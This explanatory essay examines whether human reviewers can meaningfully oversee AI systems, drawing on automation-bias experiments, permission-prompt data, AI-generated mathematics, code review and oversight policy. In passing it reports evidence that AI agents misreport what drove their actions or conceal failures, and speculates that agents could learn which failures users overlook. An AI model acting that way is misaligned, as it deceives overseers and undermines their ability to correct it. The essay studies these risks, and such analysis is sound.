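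Schlicker and colleagues showed half their participants the AI's recommendation before playing them the recording. The other half first classified the sound and stated their confidence, and could change their answer after seeing the recommendation. In the last block, the group that judged first was right 52% of the time, against 65% for the group that saw the recommendation first. The researchers had expected the group that judged first to catch more of the AI's errors, because its members had already worked through the evidence.

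The judge-first group's initial answers did not get significantly worse over the four blocks, so the problem arose when they revised them. Their confidence in those initial answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who had been told the 96% figure doubted their own hearing before they doubted the system. Automation bias, in the sense of not checking, can't explain this, since these participants had checked.

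The trial had only 24 people in each group and their scores varied widely, so it is weak evidence that judging first does harm. A rough 95% interval for the difference in the last block runs from 27 points worse to 2 points better, which makes a large benefit unlikely under these conditions. However, Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians who saw an AI's suggestion before forming their own view became more likely to defer to it, which suggests that the order does matter. It is therefore still unclear whether judge-first designs are a remedy.

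The trial has other limits. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness may account for part of the decline, and nobody can separate the effect of the AI's errors in the last block from that of the mismatched pictures. The participants also had no patient to examine. On the other hand, this AI began to fail after ten cases, whereas many doctors would have seen months of good results first. Schlicker and colleagues, citing a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, say that failures are especially hard to detect when a system has previously performed flawlessly.

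In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

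These drops are measured against cases where the suggestion was right, so they reflect the loss of useful help as well as the influence of a wrong suggestion. The researchers invented the suggestions and made 30% of those after the first ten wrong, so the figures do not show how often radiologists accept errors from a real product. They do suggest that experience helps, but that even specialists can be misled by wrong suggestions.

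### Too many cases to check

A heavy workload can have the same effect even if reviewers' trust in the system doesn't change. If n cases arrive each hour and a proper check takes m minutes, one reviewer can check at most a fraction 60/(n × m) of them. The table assumes that a check takes five minutes and finds 80% of the errors in the cases checked.

| Cases per hour | Largest share the reviewer can check | Largest share of errors caught |
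|---|---|---|
| 12 | 100% | 80% |
| 30 | 40% | 32% |
| 60 | 20% | 16% |
| 3,000 | 0.4% | 0.3% |

The last row shows the pace ProPublica reported at Cigna, 1.2 seconds per claim. These limits already assume that the reviewer takes no breaks and spends no time on the other cases. A reviewer can do better than these limits by checking only the suspicious cases, but only if wrong proposals look different from right ones before anyone opens the file.

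The limit matters more with AI because a system can produce proposals much faster than people can read them. Anthropic says permission prompts present developers with dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. At one minute each, 100 prompts would take an hour and forty minutes, and they would usually interrupt other work.

Claude Code users approve 97% of the prompts that ask permission to run a command. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* quotes an earlier figure of 93% from Anthropic, which described "approval fatigue" at the time. A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of careless review, since most of the commands are probably harmless. It is more telling that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. A plan concerns the result the user wants, and rejecting it can get them a better one. Rejecting a single command mostly delays the work,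 and the command's danger may not be obvious without careful reading.

Many users stop the prompts from appearing. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Nearly all of these users' rules allowed any command or, in Anthropic's view, came close to doing so. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether.

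Some of this acceptance reflects a different way of supervising. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, CFA UK's repost of an Anthropic study, reports that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to another repost, The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). They seem to move from approving each action (human in the loop) to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed (human on the loop). Someone who had stopped paying attention would interrupt less. But we can't tell from the interruptions how many dangerous commands went through in between.

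### What it costs to disagree

A reviewer usually only has to click to agree with the system, but disagreeing may mean writing down reasons, persuading a supervisor and keeping a customer waiting. If the override then proves wrong, the reviewer has made a mistake that the system would have avoided, which is harder to defend than approving a mistake the system also made.

Even if an organisation criticises wrong approvals and wrong overrides equally, the imbalance can be large because it is more likely to discover the wrong overrides. Suppose it discovers only one wrong approval in 20, but a supervisor checks every override and catches all the wrong ones. Let p be the reviewer's estimate of the chance that the proposal is wrong. Approving leads to criticism with probability 0.05 × p, and overriding leads to it with probability 1 − p. A reviewer who wants to avoid criticism should therefore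 override only when p is above about 95%, while one who wants to be right would override whenever p is above 50%. The effort of writing reasons for an override would widen the gap further.

The Polish job-centre clerks, who feared repercussions from supervisors, faced this imbalance. The pressure can also favour one particular answer. The bail judges facing re-election, for example, presumably feared the headlines if a defendant they released went on to commit a crime.

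Interviews in a European Commission study suggest that loyalty to an employer can also keep reviewers from overriding an AI. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues interviewed 13 professionals in banking and human resources who had taken part in a larger experiment. These professionals saw their role as representing their employer's perspective and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of what was fair, they put the company first. They also wanted more guidance on when to override an AI, and worried that they got no feedback on whether their decisions or the AI's had been right. Interviews with 13 volunteers can't show how common these attitudes are. But reviewers have good reason to accept an AI's proposal if they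 don't know when their employer wants them to override it and never learn whether their last override was correct.

### When the system gives its reasons

An explanation might make it easier to disagree, because it gives the reviewer something specific to check, but it might also make a bad recommendation more convincing. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, with 228 people who screened 48 entries to a competition for ideas in global health. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making*, 72 of the screeners were experts and 156 were not. One group worked alone, a second saw a recommendation from GPT-4, an older language model, to pass or fail each entry, and a third saw such a recommendation with a written rationale.

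Lane and colleagues found that, across 3,002 decisions, screeners with AI were 19% more likely than those working alone to agree with its recommendation, particularly when it recommended rejection. Screeners followed the AI's explanations more when the explanations were persuasive and consistent across criteria. The added agreement was an improvement on average, because screeners made better decisions with AI than alone, whether they saw only its recommendation or a written rationale as well. But the rationales made decisions no better than the recommendations alone did, and there was some evidence that they led screeners to reject unconventional ideas with high potential.

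It is less clear how much the explanations themselves raised agreement. Lane and colleagues say the explanations increased compliance, but Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a later account of the experiment, puts agreement at about 75% with or without an explanation, compared with 54% for people who never saw the recommendation. On those figures, the recommendation alone accounts for nearly all of the increase.

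The explanations may instead have affected which recommendations people rejected. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* quotes the researchers as saying that the explanations suppressed "productive overrides", meaning useful rejections. However, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, tracked screeners' mouse movements and found that those who engaged more deeply with the AI's reasons for failing an entry on objective criteria overrode it more often, especially when they had a written rationale. Whether an explanation helps or misleads reviewers may therefore depend on how closely they examine it.

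Khanna, Wang and colleagues measured the two effects separately in *AI Transparency Paradox*. In 3,855 diagnostic decisions by 257 medical students, explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when the AI was wrong. If those effects held for an AI that was right 90% of the time, explanations would raise overall accuracy by about 3.4 points (0.9 × 4.3 − 0.1 × 4.6). A hospital that measured only overall accuracy would count this as a success, even though its doctors had become worse at catching the AI's errors. Opposite effects like these may be one reason Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference on average.

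Explanations can also fail to expose an AI's systematic errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment in which predictions from a deliberately biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. When the predictions came with explanations, accuracy was 63.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Reviewers who resist and are still influenced

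Most of this evidence suggests that people accept too much of what AI proposes. The experiment behind Gaudeul and colleagues' interviews found that people accepted too little, but the AI's bias still affected their decisions. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, ran the experiment in 2023 with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made twelve choices between two applicants for a loan or a job. The applicants were real people who had earlier taken an arithmetic test and played a game that measured whether they repaid money. The professionals earned more if the person they chose had done well.

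One group decided alone, and two had advice from an AI. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality to predict performance, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" AI ignored both characteristics. The researchers told both AI-assisted groups which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no difference to how often people followed the advice. In a conference abstract, Gaudeul and colleagues report that participants followed it in 55% of cases with both systems. Choosing between the two applicants by coin toss would have matched the advice 50% of the time. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, so Gaudeul and colleagues describe them as showing algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias.

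The generic AI nonetheless changed who got chosen. Professionals deciding alone had tended to favour women. The fair AI eliminated that preference, and the generic AI turned it into a preference for men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italian applicants. The professionals' own preferences had about as much influence with either AI as without one. So the reviewers frequently overrode the AI, but often for reasons that had little to do with its bias, and the bias still affected the decisions they didn't override.

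An experiment at the University of Washington had a different result. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that participants chose three of five job candidates to interview, with advice from an AI that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased, and their choices mirrored its bias. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, so participants had little except the advice to tell them apart. The professionals in the European experiment could see differences in education, income and interview scores, and many had firm views on which of these mattered. This may explain why they resisted the advice more. If so, reviewers would defer most in close cases, where they have the least evidence of their own to weigh against the recommendation.

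## Approving work the reviewer cannot check

In the last section's experiments, the reviewers who missed errors usually had the evidence in front of them. A radiologist misled by a wrong suggestion could still look at the mammogram, and the testers who approved a dangerous command could see it on their screens. But an AI system can now do so much work before anyone reviews it that even a careful person with plenty of time may be unable to tell whether the result is right.

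### From judging the machine to reading its summary

Engineers often describe automation in levels. At the bottom, a person does the whole task, and at the top, a machine does it without asking or telling anyone. Human in the loop is somewhere in the middle, and human on the loop is a little higher. These levels describe who makes the final decision, but two systems at the same level can place very different demands on the person who makes it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) similarly argues that formal accounts of how the user's role changes as AI agents gain autonomy leave out the mental demands that each change makes on the user.

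Suppose a self-employed decorator applies to a bank for a loan. In the older arrangement, an experienced loan officer reads the tax returns and bank statements, and a scoring program proposes a refusal. The officer has her own view of the file, so she can tell when the score is odd. For example, the program may have counted uneven monthly income against the applicant, but she knows that decorators earn most of their money in summer.

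In the newer arrangement, an AI agent handles the application first. It frames the question as whether recent income covers the repayments, collects three months of bank statements, rejects alternatives such as a smaller loan, and writes half a page recommending refusal. The officer reads this summary and approves the recommendation. If the decorator applied in February, every sentence of the summary could be true and the recommendation still wrong, because a decorator's income over three winter months is a poor guide to the whole year. To find the problem, the officer would have to wonder about the other nine months, get the statements and redo much of the assessment.

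Both arrangements are human in the loop, but in the newer one many errors happen before the reviewer sees anything. Let v be the share of the system's errors that are visible in the material the reviewer reads, and q the share of those visible errors that she catches. The share of all errors she catches is then

c = v × q

If a quarter of the errors are visible in the summary and the reviewer catches 80% of those (q), she catches 20% of all errors (c). Even if she learned to read summaries perfectly, she would catch only 25%. A tester who plants mistakes in the summary measures q, and might report that she catches 80% of errors. To measure c, the tester has to plant mistakes earlier, for instance by giving the agent incomplete statements.

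### Verification and authorisation

Authorising a proposal and verifying that it is correct can each happen without the other. A bank might refuse a loan without anyone having checked the reasons, or confirm that an applicant fails its criteria and lend anyway. The two were easy to confuse under the older arrangement because the same person did both at once.

In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, Lumbroso (2026) similarly distinguishes approving an agent's output from understanding it. He argues that a person can satisfy a rule that requires only approval or rejection without understanding anything about the output. He allows that even a one-word approval can follow real deliberation if the reasoning is on record and the approver has read it.

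A person who cannot verify a proposal can still authorise it responsibly if they know who or what checked it, what the check covered, and how bad a mistake would be. A loan officer who knows that a colleague has checked a full year of statements can reasonably rely on that. Problems start when everyone assumes that someone else did the checking. Mitchell and colleagues point out that AI companies tell users to double-check outputs but provide almost none of the tools needed to do so. If the bank relies on its officer, and the officer relies on the system's good record, the officer may approve a loan that nobody has verified.

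### How hard it is to check

Sometimes the reviewer knows more than the system, as the Allegheny County screeners did when the risk tool had the wrong inputs. When such a reviewer disagrees with the system, that is a useful warning, because the reviewer has a good chance of being right.

The chance that a reviewer is right to overrule an AI system falls as the system improves. *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece from the World Economic Forum, reports that people with PhDs answer about 65% of questions correctly on GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science, while the leading AI model in 2026 scores about 94%. It cautions that the comparison is imperfect. If an expert and a model with those scores made their mistakes independently, only the model would be right on about 33% of questions (0.94 × 0.35), and only the expert on about 4% (0.06 × 0.65). When just one of them was right, it would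 be the model about 89% of the time, so an expert who overruled the model because their own answer differed would usually replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

A weaker reviewer can still verify the work if checking it is much easier than doing it. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 by hand takes a while, but anyone can multiply 89 by 97 and see that the answer is right. It doesn't matter how much better the system is at finding factors. Much practical work allows only part of this. Lumbroso describes having AI agents build a whole mobile app in a programming language he never needed to read. He could try out each task the app was meant to support and look at screenshots, so he could verify that it did what he wanted. The agents also gave reasons for their technical choices. Those he could read and question, but only someone else could verify them. (The example is his own account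 of his own project.)

Software tests have the same limitation, because they check only the behaviour that somebody thought to test. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests, and that an agent's plan accurately described what it would do. Both shortcuts are sensible, but neither would reveal a fault that the tests don't cover and the plan doesn't mention.

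Some work is as hard to check as it is to do. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework behind much of particle physics, rests on sound foundations. According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do, and the committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. Anyone else asked to approve it today would have to rely on the committee or the company.

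### 722 manuscripts and two kinds of trust

Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model. The manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, came from an evaluation that posed about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Results took about three hours of computing on average at the level of ChatGPT Pro, the company's top subscription.

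Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports, citing the repository, that about 42% of the manuscripts' main results come with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Reviewers can trust these theorems without following the proofs, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the English one, and that the code adds no assumptions and skips no steps. That takes expertise, but usually much less work than checking a long proof line by line.

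The other results need a specialist to read the argument. If each family has one main result, about 216 results lack a Lean version. At a week each, checking them would take one specialist more than four years.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after it released a set of 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. All three came from a group without Lean proofs, according to thezvi's newsletter post *New Math from OpenAI*. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

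Three withdrawals out of 722 is about 0.4%, but that is a poor estimate of the error rate, since specialists can't have read most of the manuscripts in a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean check. Alex Townsend of Cornell told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have announced the formally verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Readers would then have known which results they could trust without checking them.

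Even a result that passes in Lean can come with a faulty explanation. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, asked ChatGPT to turn a short written proof into Lean. The theorem, which is true, was that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The written proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original equals 1. ChatGPT found the correct factors and returned a valid Lean proof. Someone who saw only that the Lean version passed could easily have concluded that the written proof was sound.

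Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. That proof is separate from the 722 manuscripts. In one place, the paper states a bound that needs four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean code needs five, so it proves a weaker result. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. The mismatch matters to a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the paper, but not to someone who only needs the final result.

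The researchers also argue that translating written mathematics faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Their claim covers the task of translating every possible text, and particular passages can be much easier to compare. ChatGPT found the four-versus-five mismatch in under three and a half minutes once the researchers had pointed it to the right lemma.

A proof checker also cannot determine whether a published result matters or who will correct it if it is wrong. OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about how to release 722 AI-created mathematics manuscripts. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) notes that the consultation was not an endorsement of the proofs. The group's members say that people still need to understand machine-made arguments, verify them collectively and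 take responsibility for what gets published.

### A company that doubled its code

Software companies face the same problem every day, usually without a tool as thorough as Lean. Developers submit changes as "pull requests", which colleagues traditionally review before the changes are merged into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

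By April 2026, the average active developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the figure for early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. Total volume had grown 3.1-fold, but the number of human reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share covered by AI review tools rose from about 19% to 84%.

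The table applies those shares to the growth in volume, starting from 100 pull requests. The figures are approximate.

| Human review | Early 2025 | End of study |
|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People therefore commented on more pull requests than before, roughly in line with the growth in the number of reviewers. Most of the increase in pull requests was in silent approvals and in changes that no person reviewed, which rose about ninefold. A reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without commenting, so the table can't show how many of the 146 silent approvals were a formality.

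The share of changes that developers later reversed, or "reverted", stayed about the same. The share that merged declined from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. These rates can't establish that review remained as good as before, or that the lost review was unnecessary. A reviewer who approves everything produces a high merge rate. Reverts are more informative, but they depend on how many faults the code had to begin with, how many of them the reviewers caught, and how many anyone noticed afterwards.

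Suppose 10% of changes are faulty and review catches 30% of the faults. Then 7% of changes are faulty when they ship. If AI reduced the faulty share to 8% but review caught only 12.5% of faults, 7% would still ship faulty. The revert rate would stay the same even though review had become much less effective. It would also stay the same if human review had never caught many faults.

He and colleagues read their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They add that reverts miss many defects, outages and hard-to-maintain code. The company was also an unusually favourable setting, with no limit on AI tool spending.

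Evidence from other projects is mixed. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular public projects, though maintainers may have read some without recording it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people typically reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points across 224 organisations. Weighting the results by contributor eliminated the gap, which suggests that a few very active contributors account for much of it.

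However, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five coding agents drew more comments than human-written ones. At He and colleagues' company, AI-authored pull requests also received about 9% more human comments than comparable ones by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. So reviewers may examine some AI-written changes more closely while many others get no human attention.

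### Losing the skill to check

Reviewers who no longer do the work may also get worse at checking it. Mitchell and colleagues trace this argument to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a system can do, the less its operators practise and the less they know about what is going on, so they are least prepared to step in when they are most needed.

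Lacking the skill to check AI work is a different problem from inattention. A tired reviewer may recover after a break, but a lawyer who has spent two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts, in the World Economic Forum's example, may no longer be able to tell what a draft has left out. A new lawyer who has only reviewed such drafts may never learn to. A firm could overlook the problem for years, because its experienced staff learned the job before the AI arrived and can still catch what their juniors miss.

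Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer." An agent's user has to pursue their own goal while approving steps, judging whether each step is safe and keeping track of a changing plan. The agent produces text faster than anyone can read it, and the important details may be spread across several tools. Users therefore approve quickly. As a result, they get less practice at the work and understand less of what the agent is doing, which makes the next approval harder to get right.

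They also describe how training could make this worse. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using signals from users, such as whether they approve of an output. If tired users approve confidently worded plans that are easy to skim, and developers count those approvals as successes, training will favour such plans. An agent could even learn which failures its users tend to overlook. This could happen without any developer intending it, if they measure approval instead of correctness.

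People plausibly approve more when there is too much to read, and the data on permission prompts support this. The training loop is more speculative. Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential" and offer no measurements of a deployed agent becoming harder to oversee in this way. Their evidence on skill includes users' own reports and early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. Neither shows that a loan officer has become worse at spotting a bad refusal. A better test would take the system away and compare how well people do the task with how well they did it before they had the system, and with how well similar people do it who never had the system. Without that second group, a change in the cases or the staff could look like a loss of skill.

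One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. A second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but say that judging an explanation requires the same skills that are fading. A third is that better-aligned systems will need less oversight. They answer that such systems do not yet exist, and that training on users' approval is a poor way to build them if users can no longer judge what they approve.

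The reply to the third objection is weaker than it looks if a system's error rate can fall without users' approval. The computer could check the Lean proofs without mathematicians approving them. By the break-even condition, a less skilled reviewer who rarely overrides a very accurate system may also do less harm than a confident one. But the organisation then has to justify the system by its accuracy, because the reviewer is no longer a reason to trust it.

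### Signing work that other people did

People in charge have long approved work they could not have done. Ministers approve regulations that specialists drafted, judges rely on scientific evidence they could not have produced, and chief executives sign accounts they would need years of training to prepare. If that is acceptable, it may seem unfair to require that a loan officer be able to redo an AI's assessment.

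The comparison is partly fair, because a minister doesn't have time to redo every calculation before signing. But the signature depends on the main safeguard, which is that other people have already done most of the checking or can challenge the result afterwards.

A minister can ask an economist on staff where a figure came from, and an economist who invented it may lose a job and a reputation. An AI agent can also answer questions, but Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that agents sometimes misreport what drove their actions or conceal failures. An agent has no career to lose, and although the company that built it has a reputation and perhaps legal duties, these rarely bear on a single loan decision. However, a bank can run the same AI on 10,000 old loan applications and count its mistakes, which it could never do with an employee.

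Human staff also tailor their work to the boss. Lumbroso notes that economists call this the principal–agent problem, in which someone working for another person may pursue approval rather than the result that person wants. He argues that it gets worse when agents supervise other agents, because each one tailors its work to a guess about what the one above will accept, and the errors in those guesses build up. A reason that a third party can test helps at any point in the chain. For example, someone can check the code to test the claim "I kept the newer version because the older one still used a feature we removed", but can't do the same with "I kept the best version".

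Adversaries also matter because they look for flaws, as an opposing lawyer does in expert evidence and an opposition party does in a regulation. The mathematicians who examined the 722 manuscripts had the files, the expertise and often a reason to be sceptical. A borrower who is refused a loan has a strong motive to challenge the decision, but may never see the agent's working and may not appeal.

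A second AI could act as the adversary. If the first AI is wrong in 2% of cases and the second catches 80% of those errors, only 0.4% of cases would reach the reviewer with an undetected error. But if the second system has learned from similar data and shares most of the first one's blind spots, it might catch only 20%, leaving 1.6%. In each of those cases, the reviewer would see two systems agreeing and might understandably, but wrongly, become more confident. AI review tools that check AI-written code carry the same risk, and a company would need seeded errors to measure it.

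Professions add checks such as licensing, audits and rules that separate the person who prepares the accounts from the person who inspects them. The proof checker Lean is stricter than any of these, but it only works for claims that someone can state formally, and there is no equivalent for questions such as whether a decorator's business will survive the winter.

A reviewer's seniority or qualifications are not enough to make any of these safeguards work. Cigna's medical directors were licensed doctors, but that did not protect patients whose claims they denied in a batch. Lumbroso gives another example from Virginia, where judges sentencing people convicted of felonies departed from a risk score in ways that varied by race. The rules did not ensure that each judge's reasons were available for audit, so the pattern emerged only when researchers later analysed the decisions together.

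In the decorator's case, the bank could set up some of the checks a minister relies on. It could test the agent on past applications from people with seasonal incomes, have an independent reviewer read the full records for a sample of refusals, and show applicants which months of income the agent used. The officer could then approve a refusal she had not checked herself, knowing what others had checked. If the bank has done none of this, she has only the agent's half-page to go on, and her approval gives the decorator no evidence about whether the refusal is right.

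## Why organisations keep a review that changes nothing

An organisation can benefit from requiring human approval even when the approval does nothing for the person the decision affects. In the decorator's case, the officer's signature lets the bank tell customers, regulators and courts that a person decided. The company that sold the AI and the managers who run the process have their own reasons to keep the review.

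### Who benefits from the signature

Even a nominal reviewer may give a deployer some legal cover by helping it argue that a decision was not solely automated. Having a reviewer can also reassure the public. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes how Allegheny County's Department of Human Services responded to concern that its risk tool would decide which families to investigate. The department said that supervisors had "full discretion", and that the tool had few if any unintended ill effects because workers were willing to use their own judgement. The screeners' record while the tool was faulty partly supports that claim, but an agency whose staff caught no errors could say the same.

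A human reviewer lets a developer say that the customer makes the decision and that the customer's staff should have caught any mistake. Northpointe, whose COMPAS tool scores a defendant's chance of being arrested again, acknowledged that the score could be wrong and told staff to override it where appropriate. A human reviewer can also spare a developer some regulation. US law exempts certain medical software from the approval process for medical devices if a health professional can review the basis for its recommendations. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reports that Duke University's team worked closely with officials to make sure its Sepsis Watch system qualified. The paper also notes that the exemption depends on what the designer intends, not on whether the software needs a person to work.

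Green says that human oversight lets governments and vendors "have it both ways". Austria's public employment service justifies using an algorithm to sort jobseekers by saying it is objective and precise, but calls it a mere "second opinion" when people criticise it. Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial-recognition match, and all three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said facial recognition had not failed, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

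Managers also have a more personal reason to keep the review, since they could be blamed for errors made without it. The reviewer in the earlier example corrected 24 errors in 10,000 decisions and introduced 98, so removing the review would cut the total from 274 errors to 200. Nobody could identify the 98 people who now got the right decision, but each of the 200 who got a wrong one could ask why no human had looked at their case. The reviewer would have approved 176 of those 200 errors anyway, but the manager could not show which ones.

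### Why nobody inside measures it

A seeded-error test could show what the review achieves, but the organisation has little to gain from running one. If reviewers catch most errors, nothing changes. If they catch very few, the organisation has to pay for slower reviews, give up the benefits of having a reviewer, or continue with a process it knows doesn't work. Continuing could be especially awkward in a lawsuit, where the other side can demand internal documents.

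The developer has no more reason to ask whether the review changes anything, because it answers complaints by saying that customers should catch the errors. Reviewers might lose their jobs if the review were found to change nothing. Crootof and colleagues note that professionals who want to protect their jobs often argue that someone has to correct the machine's mistakes. This is easy to argue as long as nobody counts the corrections.

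High costs would normally lead someone to question a review, but a ceremonial approval costs very little. If a doctor's time is worth $200 an hour, signing 300,000 denials at the pace ProPublica reported would cost about $20,000, or 7 cents each. Spending five minutes reading each claim would cost about $17 a claim, and the finance department would soon ask what the spending achieved.

Anthropic tested how well people check Claude Code's commands, but it had an automated replacement to promote. Other organisations may have run similar tests and not published the results. Outsiders can't easily test these reviews themselves, partly because policymakers who call for a human reviewer rarely say what the reviewer should accomplish. Crootof and colleagues argue that without a stated goal, nobody can tell whether adding a person has worked.

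### Green's case against oversight policies

Green collected 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms: 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about risk tools used in American criminal justice and child welfare. He chose those tools because they were controversial, so his counts don't show how common each approach to oversight is. He mainly argues that people can't do what any of these approaches requires.

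Twenty of the documents restrict solely automated decisions. Green objects that, read literally, such a rule has no effect once anyone signs off on the decision. Green also points out that in courts and welfare agencies, a person usually made the final decision already.

Fourteen of the policies emphasise human discretion, which Green says people tend to use badly. Police in London judged a live facial-recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. When judges in several parts of the United States overrode their risk tools, they often did so to detain people the tools would have released, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

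The other seven call for "meaningful" oversight. None defines the term precisely, but Green finds three common requirements. Reviewers must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on its output. He objects that most reviewers in high-stakes settings can already disagree, that explanations often increase trust in wrong outputs, and that automation bias persists even when people are trained and explicitly told to verify the output.

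Green also concludes from this that oversight policies make faulty systems acceptable. His main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS scores in sentencing. The court was worried about errors and bias, so it required a list of known concerns with each score and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It then upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this circular, because there is no reason to use a score that must not change any sentences, and if it may change them, the court should have asked whether it was good enough to use.

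That dilemma is slightly oversimplified, because a score can reasonably tip a few close cases without deciding any of them alone. But the court answered a doubt about the tool by pointing to the judge, with little evidence that judges could correct for its faults.

Green's claim about what people can do is also broader than the evidence now supports. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people improved on the AI when they were better at the task than it was, and Green himself cites the Allegheny County screeners as an exception. His criticism is strongest against policies that require a reviewer without checking whether the reviewer has any knowledge the system lacks.

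The claim about legitimacy depends on what agencies would do if they couldn't point to a reviewer. In Michigan, according to Crootof and colleagues, the unemployment agency's MIDAS system accused people of fraud and took money from their wages and tax refunds without human involvement. An audit later found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. The reviewed cases may have differed in other ways, but the gap is large, and the state agreed to involve a person in every fraud finding. So agencies sometimes adopt very inaccurate systems even without a reviewer to point to, and a reviewer may prevent some errors. But a process in which nearly half of the fraud accusations are wrong is still indefensible, which supports Green's view that an algorithm needing so many corrections should be repaired or withdrawn. He would require agencies to justify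 the algorithm itself in public before adopting it.

### A person as a cure for a machine's weakness

Policymakers can create an empty review with good intentions. Crootof and colleagues trace the mistake to a habit of dividing up work by what people and machines each do better. Paul Fitts drew up an early list of these strengths in 1951, for air traffic control. He listed machines as better at routine, repetitive tasks and people as better at improvising. So when an algorithm seems too rigid, adding a flexible human looks sensible. Crootof and colleagues call this the "MABA-MABA trap", short for "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

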